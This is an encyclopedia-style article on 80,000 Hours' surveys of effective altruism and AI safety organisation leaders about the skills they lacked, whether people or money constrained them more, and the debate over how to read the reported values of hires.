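# 80,000 Hours surveys of the skills that AI safety and effective altruism organisations lack

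## The idea of a talent gap and the first survey, 2015 to 2016

80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in July 2011, according to the EA Forum entry *80,000 Hours*. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or time. From 2016 the charity asked leaders of EA organisations, several of which worked on AI safety, which skills their organisations lacked and whether a shortage of people or of money limited them more. Most of the later surveys took place at the Leaders Forum, an annual invitation-only meeting for a few dozen senior people. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, runs the meeting, according to the EA Forum's page on it.

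The answers mattered because many of the charity's readers were choosing between direct work, which means working on a problem themselves in research, policy or a charity, and earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. In its early years 80,000 Hours was best known for recommending earning to give, but by 2015 its founders thought this reputation overstated how strongly they favoured it. In July of that year 80,000 Hours (2015) published a correction by MacAskill, who admitted that the charity had led heavily with earning to give as a marketing strategy and regretted how firmly the idea had stuck. He had asked four staff members, including himself, what share of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. Their answers were 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%.

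One of MacAskill's reasons was that effective altruism organisations generally reported a greater shortage of talent than of money. Another was the arrival of a very large donor, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It planned to spend most of its billions over the following 30 to 40 years. Its grants went largely through Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety in 2015 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

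A month later Hurford disputed the 15% figure in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, proposing that 50% and perhaps as many as 80% of the movement should earn to give. The Against Malaria Foundation had two full-time staff and could use about $5 million more in 2015, so each employee created room for $2.5 million in donations. A typical person earning to give donated $9,500 a year by the lowest estimate, so matching one such employee would take 263 donors. Hurford conceded that few new charity workers would be so productive, and also considered the case in which donors only pay salaries. If a staff member cost $50,000 a year and only 15% of the movement earned to give, each donor would have to give over $330,000. (Dividing 85 salaries among 15 donors actually gives about $283,000, which is still unrealistic.) Hurford thought one donor per worker was about right if donations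 averaged $50,000.

### Todd's argument for talent gaps

In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, Todd (2015) replied to the malaria example on 27 November. He argued that GiveWell had chosen the Against Malaria Foundation precisely because it could absorb a lot of money with very few people. The same reasoning would send nearly everyone into direct work if it started from GiveWell itself, or from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that needed little extra money. The right ratio therefore depended on which causes one thought best, and Todd wanted a way to tell them apart.

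Todd defined a cause as talent constrained, for a type of talent X, when one more paid worker with that talent would advance the cause far more than a donation equal to the worker's salary. Such a cause has a "talent gap". For economists, he restated the definition in terms of elasticities, which measure how strongly output responds to a proportional increase in an input. In these terms, a cause has a talent gap when its output responds much more to talent X than to the money needed to hire that talent at market rates.

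Effective Altruism Concepts, an online guide to the movement's ideas, illustrates the talent gap with two invented organisations. Both have ten staff and want to grow. The first has $5 million a year and has been hiring for a year without finding anyone suitable. The second has under $1 million, just enough to cover its costs, and has turned away several able people who offered to join. Another $100,000 would help the second a great deal but the first only a little. Most real organisations fall somewhere between the two, and Todd also acknowledged that many causes lack both money and people.

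Todd argued that labour and capital are imperfect substitutes, and that labour comes in many types. If a salary's worth of money could always buy a worker, adding either one would have the same effect, and no cause could meet the definition. Money can still be exchanged for talent in a talent-constrained cause, but at a poor rate, because employers have to pay unusually high salaries or wait years while people train. In a footnote he added a more tentative reason, which is that it is hard to get hired people to pursue their employer's aims when nobody can easily check their work. For example, a donor might pay computer scientists who do not care about the risks of AI to research those risks. The questions are vague and daily progress is hard to judge, so the donor may end up willing to hire only people who already care about the subject, and more money achieves little once no more of them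 are available.

Vipul Naik's *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations* (2014) had looked more sceptically, a year earlier, at why an organisation with money might still fail to hire. Talented people might really be absent, but the organisation might also believe that they should work for low pay, or be unwilling to pay a newcomer far more than existing staff. Naik thought that this concern for equality within the workplace, together with irrational funders, best explained organisations' claims to be talent-constrained in practice. If he is right, some reported talent gaps reflect pay policies more than a shortage of talented people. Todd's definition does not settle whether a much higher offer would have found someone, because it compares a worker with the salary for the job.

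AI safety research was one of Todd's main examples of a cause where higher pay would not help much. Two research centres, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, had just raised large academic grants and might not be able to fill their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, the amount it estimated was needed to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd also knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but saw too few researchers to fund. The skills took many years to acquire, and few people were interested in the work.

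Readers could not check the claim about unnamed billionaires, though the $1 million grant is consistent with a donor having run out of good things to fund. Todd also mentioned funders who hesitated because they doubted that anyone could make progress on the problem. For them the priority was a demonstration that the research could work, and earlier demonstrations had brought in large increases in funding. Such a demonstration still requires capable researchers, so a shortage of money and a shortage of people can each make the other worse.

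Todd made similar claims about other fields. In international development, he argued, GiveWell would recommend another charity that met its criteria, and tens of millions of dollars would follow, but somebody had to found it. When four professors of biomedical research were asked how much annual funding they would trade for an especially good researcher, their answers ranged from around £100,000 to the millions. Todd also suspected that the movement had overlooked whole areas, such as foreign policy and government administration, because it had begun by asking where to donate and so had found places that needed donations.

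Todd made exceptions for cash transfers and the campaign against factory farming. Cash transfers to the world's poorest people could absorb enormous sums, so he thought anyone who considered them the best way to do good should treat money as the main problem. The campaign against factory farming was also short of funds. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators had told him that vegan advocacy charities had plenty of keen volunteers but not enough money to hire them, though Todd thought talent might be scarcer than money if developing meat substitutes turned out to be the best approach.

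Todd's essay forecast that talent would become scarcer relative to money over the next two to five years, and might stay that way. He expected donations from people earning to give to rise about tenfold in the next couple of years, since many of them had high earning potential and had only just started work. Open Philanthropy, which was then giving several tens of millions of dollars a year, might eventually give away $8 billion. To use that up over 40 years at a 5% return, it would have to spend about $600 million a year, made up of $400 million in returns and $200 million of the original sum. Todd expected no comparable growth in the number of people able to do direct work.

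Hurford's post already contained a reason to doubt the tenfold rise. In a 2014 survey by 80,000 Hours, people earning to give had donated $13,000 on average for the previous year and expected to reach $56,000 within three years. A smaller follow-up put the next year's average at $16,500, well short of the pace they had planned. The forecast about the big funder has proved more accurate. Tuna and Moskovitz had given more than $4 billion with Coefficient Giving's help by November 2025, and Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 alone. The growth was uneven, and Todd recalled in *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) that he had wondered for a time whether the supply of people was catching up with the supply of money.

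Todd also gave arguments against his own position. Only people with the right skills can fill a talent gap, whereas anyone can help to fill a funding gap, so research into where money does most good is useful to more people and a community can unite behind the results. He accepted that this was a reason for the movement to start with funding gaps, but thought it was time to move on. Evidence about money is also easier to gather, because a donor can expand a standard programme, run a randomised trial and expect similar results from the next donation, whereas hiring a gifted manager can't be repeated in the same way. Donating also suits people who are only partly committed, since someone who is "30% altruistic", in Todd's phrase, can give away 30% of their income but can seldom devote 30% of their job to doing good.

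Despite these objections, Todd recommended earning to give to people with a strong fit for quantitative trading or technology start-ups, to those very unsure which causes to support, and to those already doing well at it. He thought too many people were choosing it. He had a stake in the answer, since the importance of talent gaps added to the importance of a careers charity, and he named 80,000 Hours as an organisation that could play a major role in filling them. The term did not last, and in April 2019 80,000 Hours added a note to the essay saying that talk of "talent gaps" had caused confusion.

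### From informal questions to a survey

Todd suggested that one way to measure the balance was to ask leaders how they would trade extra funding against potential hires. Tyler Alterman and Roxanne Heston had recently asked 15 leaders of effective altruism organisations, informally, which talent they most needed, and Todd reported his impression of the recurring themes. Leaders wanted AI safety researchers, people who knew the policy world, generalist researchers, managers who could get things done, operations staff to handle finance and administration, and people good at media and outreach. They wanted all of these people to have "an effective altruist mindset", which considerably narrows the pool of candidates. Todd did not say how many leaders wanted each skill.

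80,000 Hours surveyed 16 organisations in August 2016 and published the results in March 2017 as *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* Four of the 16 worked wholly or partly on risks from AI: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI Impacts, and the two university centres from Todd's example. GiveWell, Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours itself also took part. Each organisation marked the roles it was looking to fill.

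| Role | Organisations looking to hire (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Generalist researchers | 10 |
| Web developers | 7 |
| Management | 7 |
| Operations | 6 |
| Marketing and outreach | 5 |
| Administrators and assistants | 5 |

The list of options shaped this result. It had no entry for AI researchers, so respondents could mention the shortage at the centre of Todd's argument only in the open comments, where they named AI researchers, economists, biologists and policy experts. Several respondents also wrote that the community as a whole needed specialists more than generalists, even though generalist researchers topped the table. The two answers are compatible, since an organisation may need to hire for different skills from those the wider movement lacks. Some of the demand was short-lived. 80,000 Hours' next survey report, *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*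 (2017), listed web development among the less-mentioned skills.

80,000 Hours asked each organisation to rate itself on a scale from 1 (predominantly talent constrained) to 5 (funding constrained), with 3 as neutral. The average was 2.1. It fell to 1.6 when weighted by the size of the organisation, which means that the larger organisations rated themselves as more talent constrained.

Management teams at the same organisations spent an average of 12% of their time on fundraising and 9% on hiring, with a median of 10% for both. This is surprising if they lacked people more than money. 80,000 Hours offered some possible explanations. The organisations may have believed that the right candidates did not exist, so more searching would be wasted. They may have been neglecting recruitment, or spending their time on keeping existing staff, which eases a shortage of people but does not count as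 hiring. The survey had no data that could show which explanation was right. The answer matters because, if managers were neglecting recruitment, part of the solution lay with them rather than with the career choices of 80,000 Hours' readers.

The figure most relevant to those choices came from asking each organisation to consider the last person it had hired and say how much in donations would make it indifferent between hiring that person and not. Twelve organisations answered. The median was $307,000 and the average was $505,000, pulled up by a few very high answers. 80,000 Hours turned the average into a rule of thumb. Someone as skilled as these recent hires should earn to give instead if their donations, over the few years that the job would have lasted, would total more than $500,000.

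But the charity did not specify in its question whether the donation would be made once or every year. In a correction dated 27 March 2017, it divided the figures by four, its estimate of how many years someone in their late twenties stays in a job. If leaders meant a single payment covering all four years, the median of $307,000 is about $77,000 a year. If they meant an annual payment, the total over four years is more than $1.2 million. A software engineer as capable as the typical recent hire might be able to donate $100,000 a year. The organisation would prefer the donations if the $307,000 covers all four years, but would much prefer to hire the engineer if it is an annual figure.

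Even the lower figure is substantial, because an organisation that does not hire someone also keeps the salary. Adding $77,000 to the roughly $50,000 that Hurford had allowed for a year's salary and overheads makes the median hire worth about two and a half times what they cost. This supports Todd's view that these organisations were short of people, but the estimate rests on guesses by twelve employers about people they had already chosen. For the 2017 survey, 80,000 Hours reworded the question to specify a payment received today and an absence of three years.

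## What organisation leaders reported, 2017 to 2019

For the 2017 survey, 80,000 Hours tried to reach at least one person at every organisation that had full-time staff and founders who strongly identified with effective altruism. It collected most of the answers at the Leaders Forum in Oakland, California, that August, and emailed groups that had not attended. Of the 44 people it asked, 38 replied (86%). 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) covers the next survey, which used the same approach in June 2018 and received replies from 37 of 55 people (about two-thirds). In 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism compiled the questionnaire with 80,000 Hours and sent it to 56 people invited to that summer's forum, and 33 answered.

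Many of the same people took part from year to year, so agreement between the rounds is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be. The group surveyed was still small in 2024, when 25 attendees of the forum's successor answered a survey that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, helped to run.

In 2017, eight respondents came from five organisations working wholly or partly on risks from AI: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. 80,000 Hours called DeepMind "a slightly odd inclusion" but kept it because its respondent had recently left another of the surveyed organisations. In 2018, OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley joined with one respondent each, but the total from AI organisations was again eight.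 In 2019 the total was seven, from MIRI, DeepMind and the two university centres, and OpenAI was no longer on the published list.

Neither 80,000 Hours nor the Centre for Effective Altruism published separate results for AI safety organisations, and 80,000 Hours withheld individual answers because most respondents had asked for anonymity. The published results therefore don't show whether AI safety organisations had greater staff shortages than the others or valued their staff more highly. A breakdown based on seven or eight answers would have been unreliable anyway.

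### The skills in demand

Respondents marked which kinds of talent their own organisation needed more of, and which kinds effective altruism as a whole needed. In 2018 and 2019 the question covered the next five years and allowed up to six choices. The table shows how many people chose each skill, first for their own organisation and then for the movement. The 2019 numbers come partly from Rethink Charity (2019), whose report on a much larger survey of the movement's members also gives some of the leaders' answers as percentages. Leaders made 351 choices in total that year, so these percentages can be converted back into counts.

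| Skill | 2017 (38 people) | 2018 (37 people) | 2019 (33 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement and setting priorities | 20 / 21 | 10 / 15 | about 31 in total |
| Generalist researchers | 20 / 13 | 19 / 14 | 17 / – |
| Management | 15 / 18 | 20 / 17 | 14 / 21 |
| Operations | 10 / 13 | 20 / 21 | 16 / about 9 |
| Government and policy experts | 6 / 23 | 7 / 23 | – / 22 |
| Machine learning and AI expertise | 9 / 14 | 11 / 19 | about 12 / about 12 |

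Judgement drew the most mentions in 2017, and its apparent sharp fall in 2018 is probably due to how the options were worded. The 2017 option covered "good calibration, wide knowledge and ability to work out what's important". In 2018, three narrower options covered the same skills: working out priorities (25 mentions), forecasting (12) and broad general knowledge (9). Together they drew 46 mentions, compared with 41 for the single option in 2017, although one person could tick more than one of the three.

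The rise of operations is harder to explain by the survey's wording. Mentions rose from 23 in 2017 to 41 in 2018, making it the most wanted skill that year. In 2019 they fell by 16, compared with 2018 counts that the Centre for Effective Altruism had adjusted for the smaller group and the larger number of choices each person made. The centre's staff thought the movement might have begun to reduce the shortage. They also noticed that more leaders wanted operations staff for their own organisations than saw a general need for them, so each may have assumed that the shortage was easing elsewhere. Some of the change could also come from new respondents.

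In all three years, policy expertise was the skill that leaders most often said the movement needed, with 23, 23 and 22 mentions, but only six or seven wanted such people for their own organisation in the first two. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether the leaders had in mind jobs in government, policy work at outside organisations, or new organisations that nobody had founded yet, so the result gave readers little help in choosing between these careers.

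The share of respondents who said the movement needed machine learning expertise rose from about 37% in 2017 to 51% in 2018, then fell to roughly 36% in 2019. The share who wanted it for their own organisation rose each year, from 24% to 30% to more than a third. In 2018, eleven people wanted this expertise for their own employer but only eight worked at the AI organisations listed, so some of the demand came from elsewhere. The survey option combined general machine-learning skill with experience in safety research, which is much rarer. Of 1,206 community members who described their backgrounds to Rethink Charity, 103 had at least three years of work or graduate study in machine learning, and 13 had that much in technical AI safety.

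A skill could rank low because it was already common in the movement, even if it was important. Philosophers came last in both 2017 and 2018, which 80,000 Hours attributed to the number of philosophy graduates already in the movement. Leaders also seldom asked for more software engineers, and software engineering was the most common background among members who answered Rethink Charity's survey, at 27%. Management was the second most common, at 18%, but leaders still wanted more of it, perhaps because they were looking for something other than three years of managing people elsewhere.

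Leaders also told 80,000 Hours that general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement decided whom they hired more often than specific skills did, so having a scarce skill did not guarantee a job.

### People against money

In 2016 each organisation placed itself on a single scale from talent constrained to funding constrained. From 2017 respondents scored the two constraints separately, so they could report both or neither. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average for talent rose from 2.6 in 2017 to 2.8 in 2018, and the average for funding rose from 1.1 to 1.5. These figures all come from one table in the 2018 report, so they are better for comparison than the 2017 report's original averages of 2.5 and 1.2. Both constraints seem to have tightened a little, though such small differences may not be meaningful. Scores varied a good deal between respondents, and some thought neither constraint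 affected their organisation much.

80,000 Hours cross-checked the scores in 2017 by asking how much more good an organisation would do over three years if its funding doubled, and how much more if its pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, doubled instead. Eighteen people answered. Weighted by the size of the organisation, the average was 28% more good from the money and 49% more from the applicants. Without the weighting, the averages were closer, at 36% and 48%, which fits the 2016 finding that larger organisations felt the shortage of people more. The comparison doesn't account for the cost of doubling a pool of applicants, which nobody knows. If that cost were very high, extra funding could still be better value.

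In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked the leaders why organisations with money did not raise pay until suitable people applied. Several answered that they could not raise one salary without raising the rest. One estimated that paying 50% more would bring in about one more candidate in ten and increase total costs by about 30%. These answers support Naik's suspicion that concern for equality among staff caused many talent constraints. Other leaders thought that pay was not the problem, and one said that the qualified people "just don't really exist". Some also worked under institutional limits on salaries.

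80,000 Hours asked 22 donors who were earning to give how much they expected to donate. After updates, the total was $11.1 million a year, rising to $38.7 million in five years. That is growth of 28% a year, but many of the organisations had been expanding their budgets by more than 50%. Only about half of the money was likely to go to organisations that build or advise the movement. Open Philanthropy could have paid for much more, but it generally avoided covering over half of an organisation's budget. 80,000 Hours warned that these organisations could become funding constrained within five years unless they found new donors.

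The scores for talent and funding hardly changed in 2019. The Centre for Effective Altruism also asked that year what else was holding organisations back, and ten of the 17 comments it published mention management, mentoring or bringing in new staff. One respondent said their organisation could have hired more researchers if it had been able to supervise them better. Another said theirs had no permanent chief executive and had frozen hiring. A third said that learning new kinds of work and training people to do it held their organisation back much more than a lack of good candidates.

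These comments complicate the idea of a talent constraint, because another junior applicant does nothing to relieve a shortage of managers and may make it worse. There were plenty of applicants by then. Rethink Charity found 607 members who had applied to an effective altruism organisation, or planned to work at one, but had never worked at one, compared with 207 who worked at one at the time.

### The value of a hire

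To put the shortage in dollars, 80,000 Hours asked leaders in 2018 to think of "a typical recent Senior/Junior hire". It then asked "how much financial compensation would you need to receive today" to be indifferent between keeping that person and seeing them "stop working for you or anyone" for three years. Because of the words "or anyone", leaders could not assume that the person would do useful work elsewhere.

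| | 2017 median | 2018 median | 2018, 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior hire | $1 million | $3 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior hire | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

The median for a senior hire tripled from 2017 to 2018, but this is weak evidence that senior staff had become three times as valuable. Between 23 and 27 people answered each question, their answers varied widely, and the average for a senior hire fell from $8.2 million to $7.4 million. The wording also changed. In 2017 leaders imagined a recent hire "not having been available" for a further three years, whereas in 2018 they imagined losing someone they had already trained, which is a bigger loss. 80,000 Hours had little confidence in the answers, and people argued for the next year over what, if anything, they implied for someone choosing a job.

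The 2018 survey also asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to immediately add a particular kind of person to the community. Eighteen people answered. For someone who could get a technical AI safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI, the median was $2.5 million, with the middle 80% of answers between $350,000 and $8.2 million. For someone who could join an AI strategy team at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute, the median was $1.43 million, with a range from $190,000 to $10 million.

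80,000 Hours expected larger sums than for existing staff, since the question was about adding a whole career rather than three years of one. Yet both medians are below the $3 million for a senior hire. The two questions may not be comparable, because answers to this one depend on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the money. Some respondents may have pictured a grant to similar work that year, and others a donation to global health decades later. For someone who cares most about AI risk, giving up the later donation is a smaller loss, which would justify a higher sum.

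Leaders also wanted to hire people soon. 80,000 Hours asked them to recall a good hire, imagine that two people of the same ability had appeared some years later instead, and say what delay would make the two options equally good. The median answer was two years. If the value of a hire shrinks at a yearly discount rate *r*, two hires in two years are worth 2/(1 + *r*)² of a hire today. Setting this equal to 1 gives *r* = √2 − 1, or about 41% a year. The median discount rate on donations was only 16%, at which $100,000 today is worth as much as $156,000 in three years.

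The 41% rate is probably too high. A few respondents told 80,000 Hours that they gave little value to the second person because they had no use for two people with the same skills. If the second hire is worth half as much as the first, the same two-year answer implies a rate of about 22%. Three people accepted a delay of only six months, which implies a rate of 300% a year. Their organisations may have had projects that would collapse without the right person, or they may have misread the question.

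### The choice of respondents

Many leaders answered difficult questions quickly. In 2017, 80,000 Hours found that many had inverted their answers to one of the trickier questions, giving 1/*x* instead of *x*. The following year, similar results made 80,000 Hours more confident in the findings, though it acknowledged that leaders might have read the earlier figures before valuing their own hires.

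A more persistent criticism was about who had been surveyed. Jacy Reese, who had taken the 2017 survey, commented on the EA Forum post announcing the results and grouped the respondents by employer. Excluding those with no affiliation, Reese counted 14 at organisations that build, fund or study the movement in general, 12.5 at those focused on the far future, 3 working on poverty and 1.5 on animals. The Sentience Institute was counted as half far future and half animals. 80,000 Hours replied that it had looked for organisations founded or now led by people from the movement. Reese thought that this rule favoured work on the far future because the field was newer, and that charities such as the Good Food Institute met the standard anyway.

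The mix of causes that respondents favour affects which skills they name as well as how they rank causes. Someone who thinks AI is the greatest risk is likely to name machine-learning experts when asked what the movement needs. Joey Savoie made a similar point about money in *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* (2018), arguing that work on the far future might have enough funding but that this didn't make the whole movement well funded. Savoie also objected to samples of "leaders" chosen by a single organisation that favoured one cause.

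80,000 Hours tested in 2018 whether its choice of respondents had affected the results. It gave each organisation one vote, split among its respondents, and found no substantial change. It also wrote to 20 people at GiveWell, or at charities that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators had recommended, who had thought of themselves as effective altruists before taking the job, and 13 replied. The test was mainly about causes, and used ratings of four donation funds. In the original group, the median ratings implied that the fund for the long-term future was about 17 times as cost-effective as the one for animal welfare. With the extra respondents included, the order stayed the same but the ratio fell to about four.

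The 2019 sample had the same weakness. Staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism listed possible guests and voted on them. The centre's director later accepted that the staff's networks had probably biased the result. The published list of respondents' employers included no organisation devoted to global poverty.

In *New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core*, Todd used Rethink Charity's survey to defend the leaders' priorities. In 2019 the leaders wanted 54% of the movement's resources to go to the long-term future and 24% to nearer-term causes. Among the roughly 450 members who rated themselves most engaged, 48% named a long-term cause as the most important and 24% a nearer-term one. Critics replied that people who disagreed with the emphasis on the long-term future might have left or stopped calling themselves engaged, which would produce the same agreement without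 anyone being persuaded.

None of this tested the skills rankings directly, but one of the 13 extra respondents in 2018 wrote that animal welfare most lacked management and operations skills. This suggests that organisations working on the long-term future were not alone in needing those skills. Nine of the 13 also scored how much talent and funding constrained them. Converted to the scale from 0 to 4, their averages were 2.6 for talent and 1.6 for funding, close to the main group's.

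The dollar values were far lower than in the main group. Six of the 13 gave them, and the medians were $275,000 for a senior hire and $37,500 for a junior one, about an eleventh and a twelfth as much. Six answers are very few, but money was probably scarcer at these charities, and a leader who badly needs donations will accept a smaller donation in exchange for a colleague.

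## The dispute over what the answers meant, 2018 to 2019

80,000 Hours used the surveys to support its existing advice that people who could do direct work well should usually prefer it to earning to give. In its 2017 report, it reasoned that if the hire valuations were right, many staff were having much more impact than they could have had as donors. It told readers who were unsure whether they might be a good fit that there was "huge value" in finding out. But it cautioned that the figures were too high for most people, because leaders had valued staff they had already chosen and partly trained. The figures applied best to someone who had an offer of a fairly senior job at one of the organisations most short of staff, suited the job very well and needed little training.

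In March 2018, Todd and Roman Duda published *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*, according to the EA Forum page on operations. 80,000 Hours, which has since given the article the milder title *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, says it drew largely on the 2017 survey and on 12 people who had worked in operations. The survey gave only moderate support, since operations came well behind judgement, research and management that year and the hire valuations did not distinguish between types of job. Todd and Duda therefore asked two people who had hired operations staff. One of them, Kyle Scott of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million. When operations topped the next survey, three months after the article appeared, 80,000 Hours called the result "consistent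 with" the article, though some leaders had probably read it by then.

The operations article is the clearest case of a survey shaping the advice. In the comments on *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience*, a reader asked how much weight the results carried in general, and 80,000 Hours (2018) answered that they were only "one piece of data" alongside years of other research. The survey covered about six of the ten priority paths, the careers the charity ranked highest, so the charity must have had other grounds for recommending the remaining four. 80,000 Hours advised anyone who might eventually fit one of these paths to try it before earning to give, often through graduate school or a junior policy job, and to keep a back-up plan.

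80,000 Hours seems to have made much of its move away from beginners before the survey that supported it. At the 2017 forum, 22 people answered a separate question about what most limited the movement. They thought the main problem was getting people who were already involved into the best opportunities and helping them achieve more there, and that reaching new people mattered less. 80,000 Hours agreed, and said it had reoriented its material in this direction "over the last year". *80,000 Hours annual review released* says the charity spent 2017 guiding engaged readers into priority paths, after a year spent on introductory content. In 2018 it concentrated on moves into more senior positions, and *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review* reports that donors and researchers typically valued speeding up such a move by one to three years at more than $1 million.

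### The applicants

If a junior employee was worth several hundred thousand dollars in donations, it was odd that employers hired slowly and turned away people who looked qualified. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (80,000 Hours, 2018) estimated that the surveyed organisations had hired about 30 to 50 people in the previous year. Open Philanthropy spent most of 2018 recruiting research analysts and hired five, although more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs.

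Hurford, who was hiring for Rethink Priorities, wrote in October 2018 that the organisation easily found junior staff and was turning down senior applicants it would have loved to employ. Hurford said that money, management time and the wish not to grow too fast all limited it more than a lack of good applicants did, and was surprised that 80,000 Hours had reported the opposite for years. Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save, a charity that raises money to fight global poverty, agreed in the same comments that money was "overwhelmingly the constraining factor" there. Todd suggested that Hurford should perhaps be pickier, since he saw large differences between potential hires. Hurford also saw large differences, but had still rejected some people who would have been a great help.

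The applicants' side became widely known in February 2019 through a pseudonymous post on the EA Forum, *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students, published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying, and applied for 20 positions without receiving an offer. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and employers paid for some of the time in four of the 20 cases. The longest application, for a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, took 50 hours and ended after the second work test. The applicant knew several others with similar records who had failed at least five times. Although nobody had literally said so, the applicant felt the message was "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people".

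Of the 20 applications, the author abandoned three, and two more were unsolicited approaches, one to an organisation that then decided to hire nobody. None of the 20 was in global health or animal welfare. A commenter who had done better that year, with a place on the same research programme, had still spent at least 101 hours on applications and waited more than six months for a rejection from an OpenAI fellowship.

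Rethink Charity's 2019 survey suggests that such frustration was common. Of 1,756 members who named barriers to getting more involved in the movement, 29% said there were too few jobs that suited them and 23% said effective altruism jobs were too hard to get. Half of those who described their career plans listed only one path, so many had no obvious alternative if it failed.

### The October 2018 reply

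80,000 Hours had published its explanation four months before the applicant's post. It mainly argued that leaders had estimated the value of a typical recent hire, someone they had already found, selected and partly trained, and who had turned out well enough to stay. An employer considering its next hire has yet to do that work and risks choosing someone who doesn't turn out well, so it can value its present staff very highly and still have little reason to advertise.

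Most of the work of hiring falls to senior staff, who have to find candidates, test them and supervise the new hire until they trust that person with important work. Most of the organisations had fewer than 30 people and could absorb only a few newcomers a year. With so few places, a better candidate for each one is worth a lot, but the employer must still reject many good candidates. A bad hire can also demoralise a small team and undo the work of several good hires. Some organisations held unusual moral views and wanted staff who shared them, which ruled out people who looked suitable on paper.

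80,000 Hours gave another reason, which concerned the figures themselves. An organisation that does not know how to use extra donations will ask for a very large sum to give up a colleague, even if it does not value the colleague highly. Leaders could have avoided this by imagining that they would pass the money on to another charity, but 80,000 Hours expected that they often hadn't.

The staff member who wrote the survey question had asked about past hires because leaders could judge their value more reliably than that of future hires. He now thought this had probably been a mistake, since most readers did not realise how much the two values differed. The reply advised readers to treat these jobs as worth aiming for but unlikely to work out, and to consider larger employers too, such as government agencies, which can train many people at once.

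### What an applicant should subtract

In the comments, Todd gave a simple model of why an organisation might value hires and still make few of them. Suppose it spends $1 million a year and produces $10 million worth of good. One more employee who adds $1 million beyond their cost increases its impact by only 10%, and its managers may have more valuable things to do than look for that person. Each hire would still be worth $1 million, more than most people could donate.

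A commenter called Alex, who had recruited for an employer outside the movement, objected that the last step ignored the managers' time. If a hire generates $1 million, but the managers could have generated $950,000 by spending the same time on something else, the hire adds only $50,000. Alex concluded that anyone able to donate more than that should earn to give. Alex saw each new explanation of why hiring was expensive as another reason to donate, because donors take up none of the managers' time. 80,000 Hours replied that donations meant for new salaries lead to the same hiring costs. Alex thought extra money had recently gone to other things, such as higher pay and grants to other groups.

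Todd accepted that applicants should use a lower figure than the survey's, but thought the reduction was small. He suggested subtracting roughly one month of a senior person's time for recruitment. If that month is worth five months of a junior employee's time, the reduction is 5 of the 36 months that a junior hire works over three years, or 14%. This would lower the 2018 median from $450,000 to about $388,000.

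He would not have subtracted the value of time spent on later supervision, because a careful respondent should already have done so. For example, if an employee raises $1 million, earns $100,000 and takes up management time that could have raised $800,000, the leader should ask for only $100,000 in compensation for losing the employee. Alex doubted that leaders had been this careful, and had found that they backed away from high figures when pressed.

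Alex's doubt seems reasonable, given how quickly many leaders answered. The 14% also leaves out training and the chance that the new employee does not work out, both of which 80,000 Hours had just described as serious. Both still apply to someone who already has a job offer, and 80,000 Hours added a note to its reply saying that the survey's numbers were inflated for such a person too.

The value of taking a job also depends on what happens to the runner-up. In the comments on the survey, a user called AGB imagined two candidates who would produce $500,000 and $400,000 a year for the same employer. By applying, the stronger candidate adds $100,000 plus whatever the weaker one produces in their next job. The total is $100,000 if the weaker one would otherwise do nothing useful, and $500,000 if they find equally good work elsewhere.

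80,000 Hours relied on the optimistic version in its operations article and argued that the survey might understate the value of a hire, because the runner-up is free to help another organisation. AGB had once found this plausible, but now thought it more likely than not that the runner-up would be unemployed for a long time or keep their old job and donate a modest sum. If that sum were $50,000, the stronger candidate would add $150,000, well under a third of what they produce for the employer. The applicant's post from the following February describes several people in this position.

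Commenters also discussed which jobs the shortage applied to. One argued that organisations would hire nearly everyone who could run a research group or manage operations without supervision, but that few people a couple of years out of university could do either. For junior jobs, the commenter said, there would always be more good candidates than managers could supervise. The commenter wanted employers to publish how many people applied for each job, so that people would not give up promising careers for jobs they were unlikely to get. Todd was unsure how strongly to encourage applications, because several people who were eventually hired had almost not applied.

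### Why not pay more?

Higher pay was the obvious remedy if organisations had money and lacked people, but some leaders had already said in the 2017 survey that they could not raise one salary without raising the rest. 80,000 Hours illustrated the cost with an organisation of ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh. At $50,000 each, the ten cost $500,000 before the rise, and the eleven cost $605,000 after it. Hiring the new person therefore adds $105,000, slightly more than twice the old salary, and about half of that goes to existing staff.

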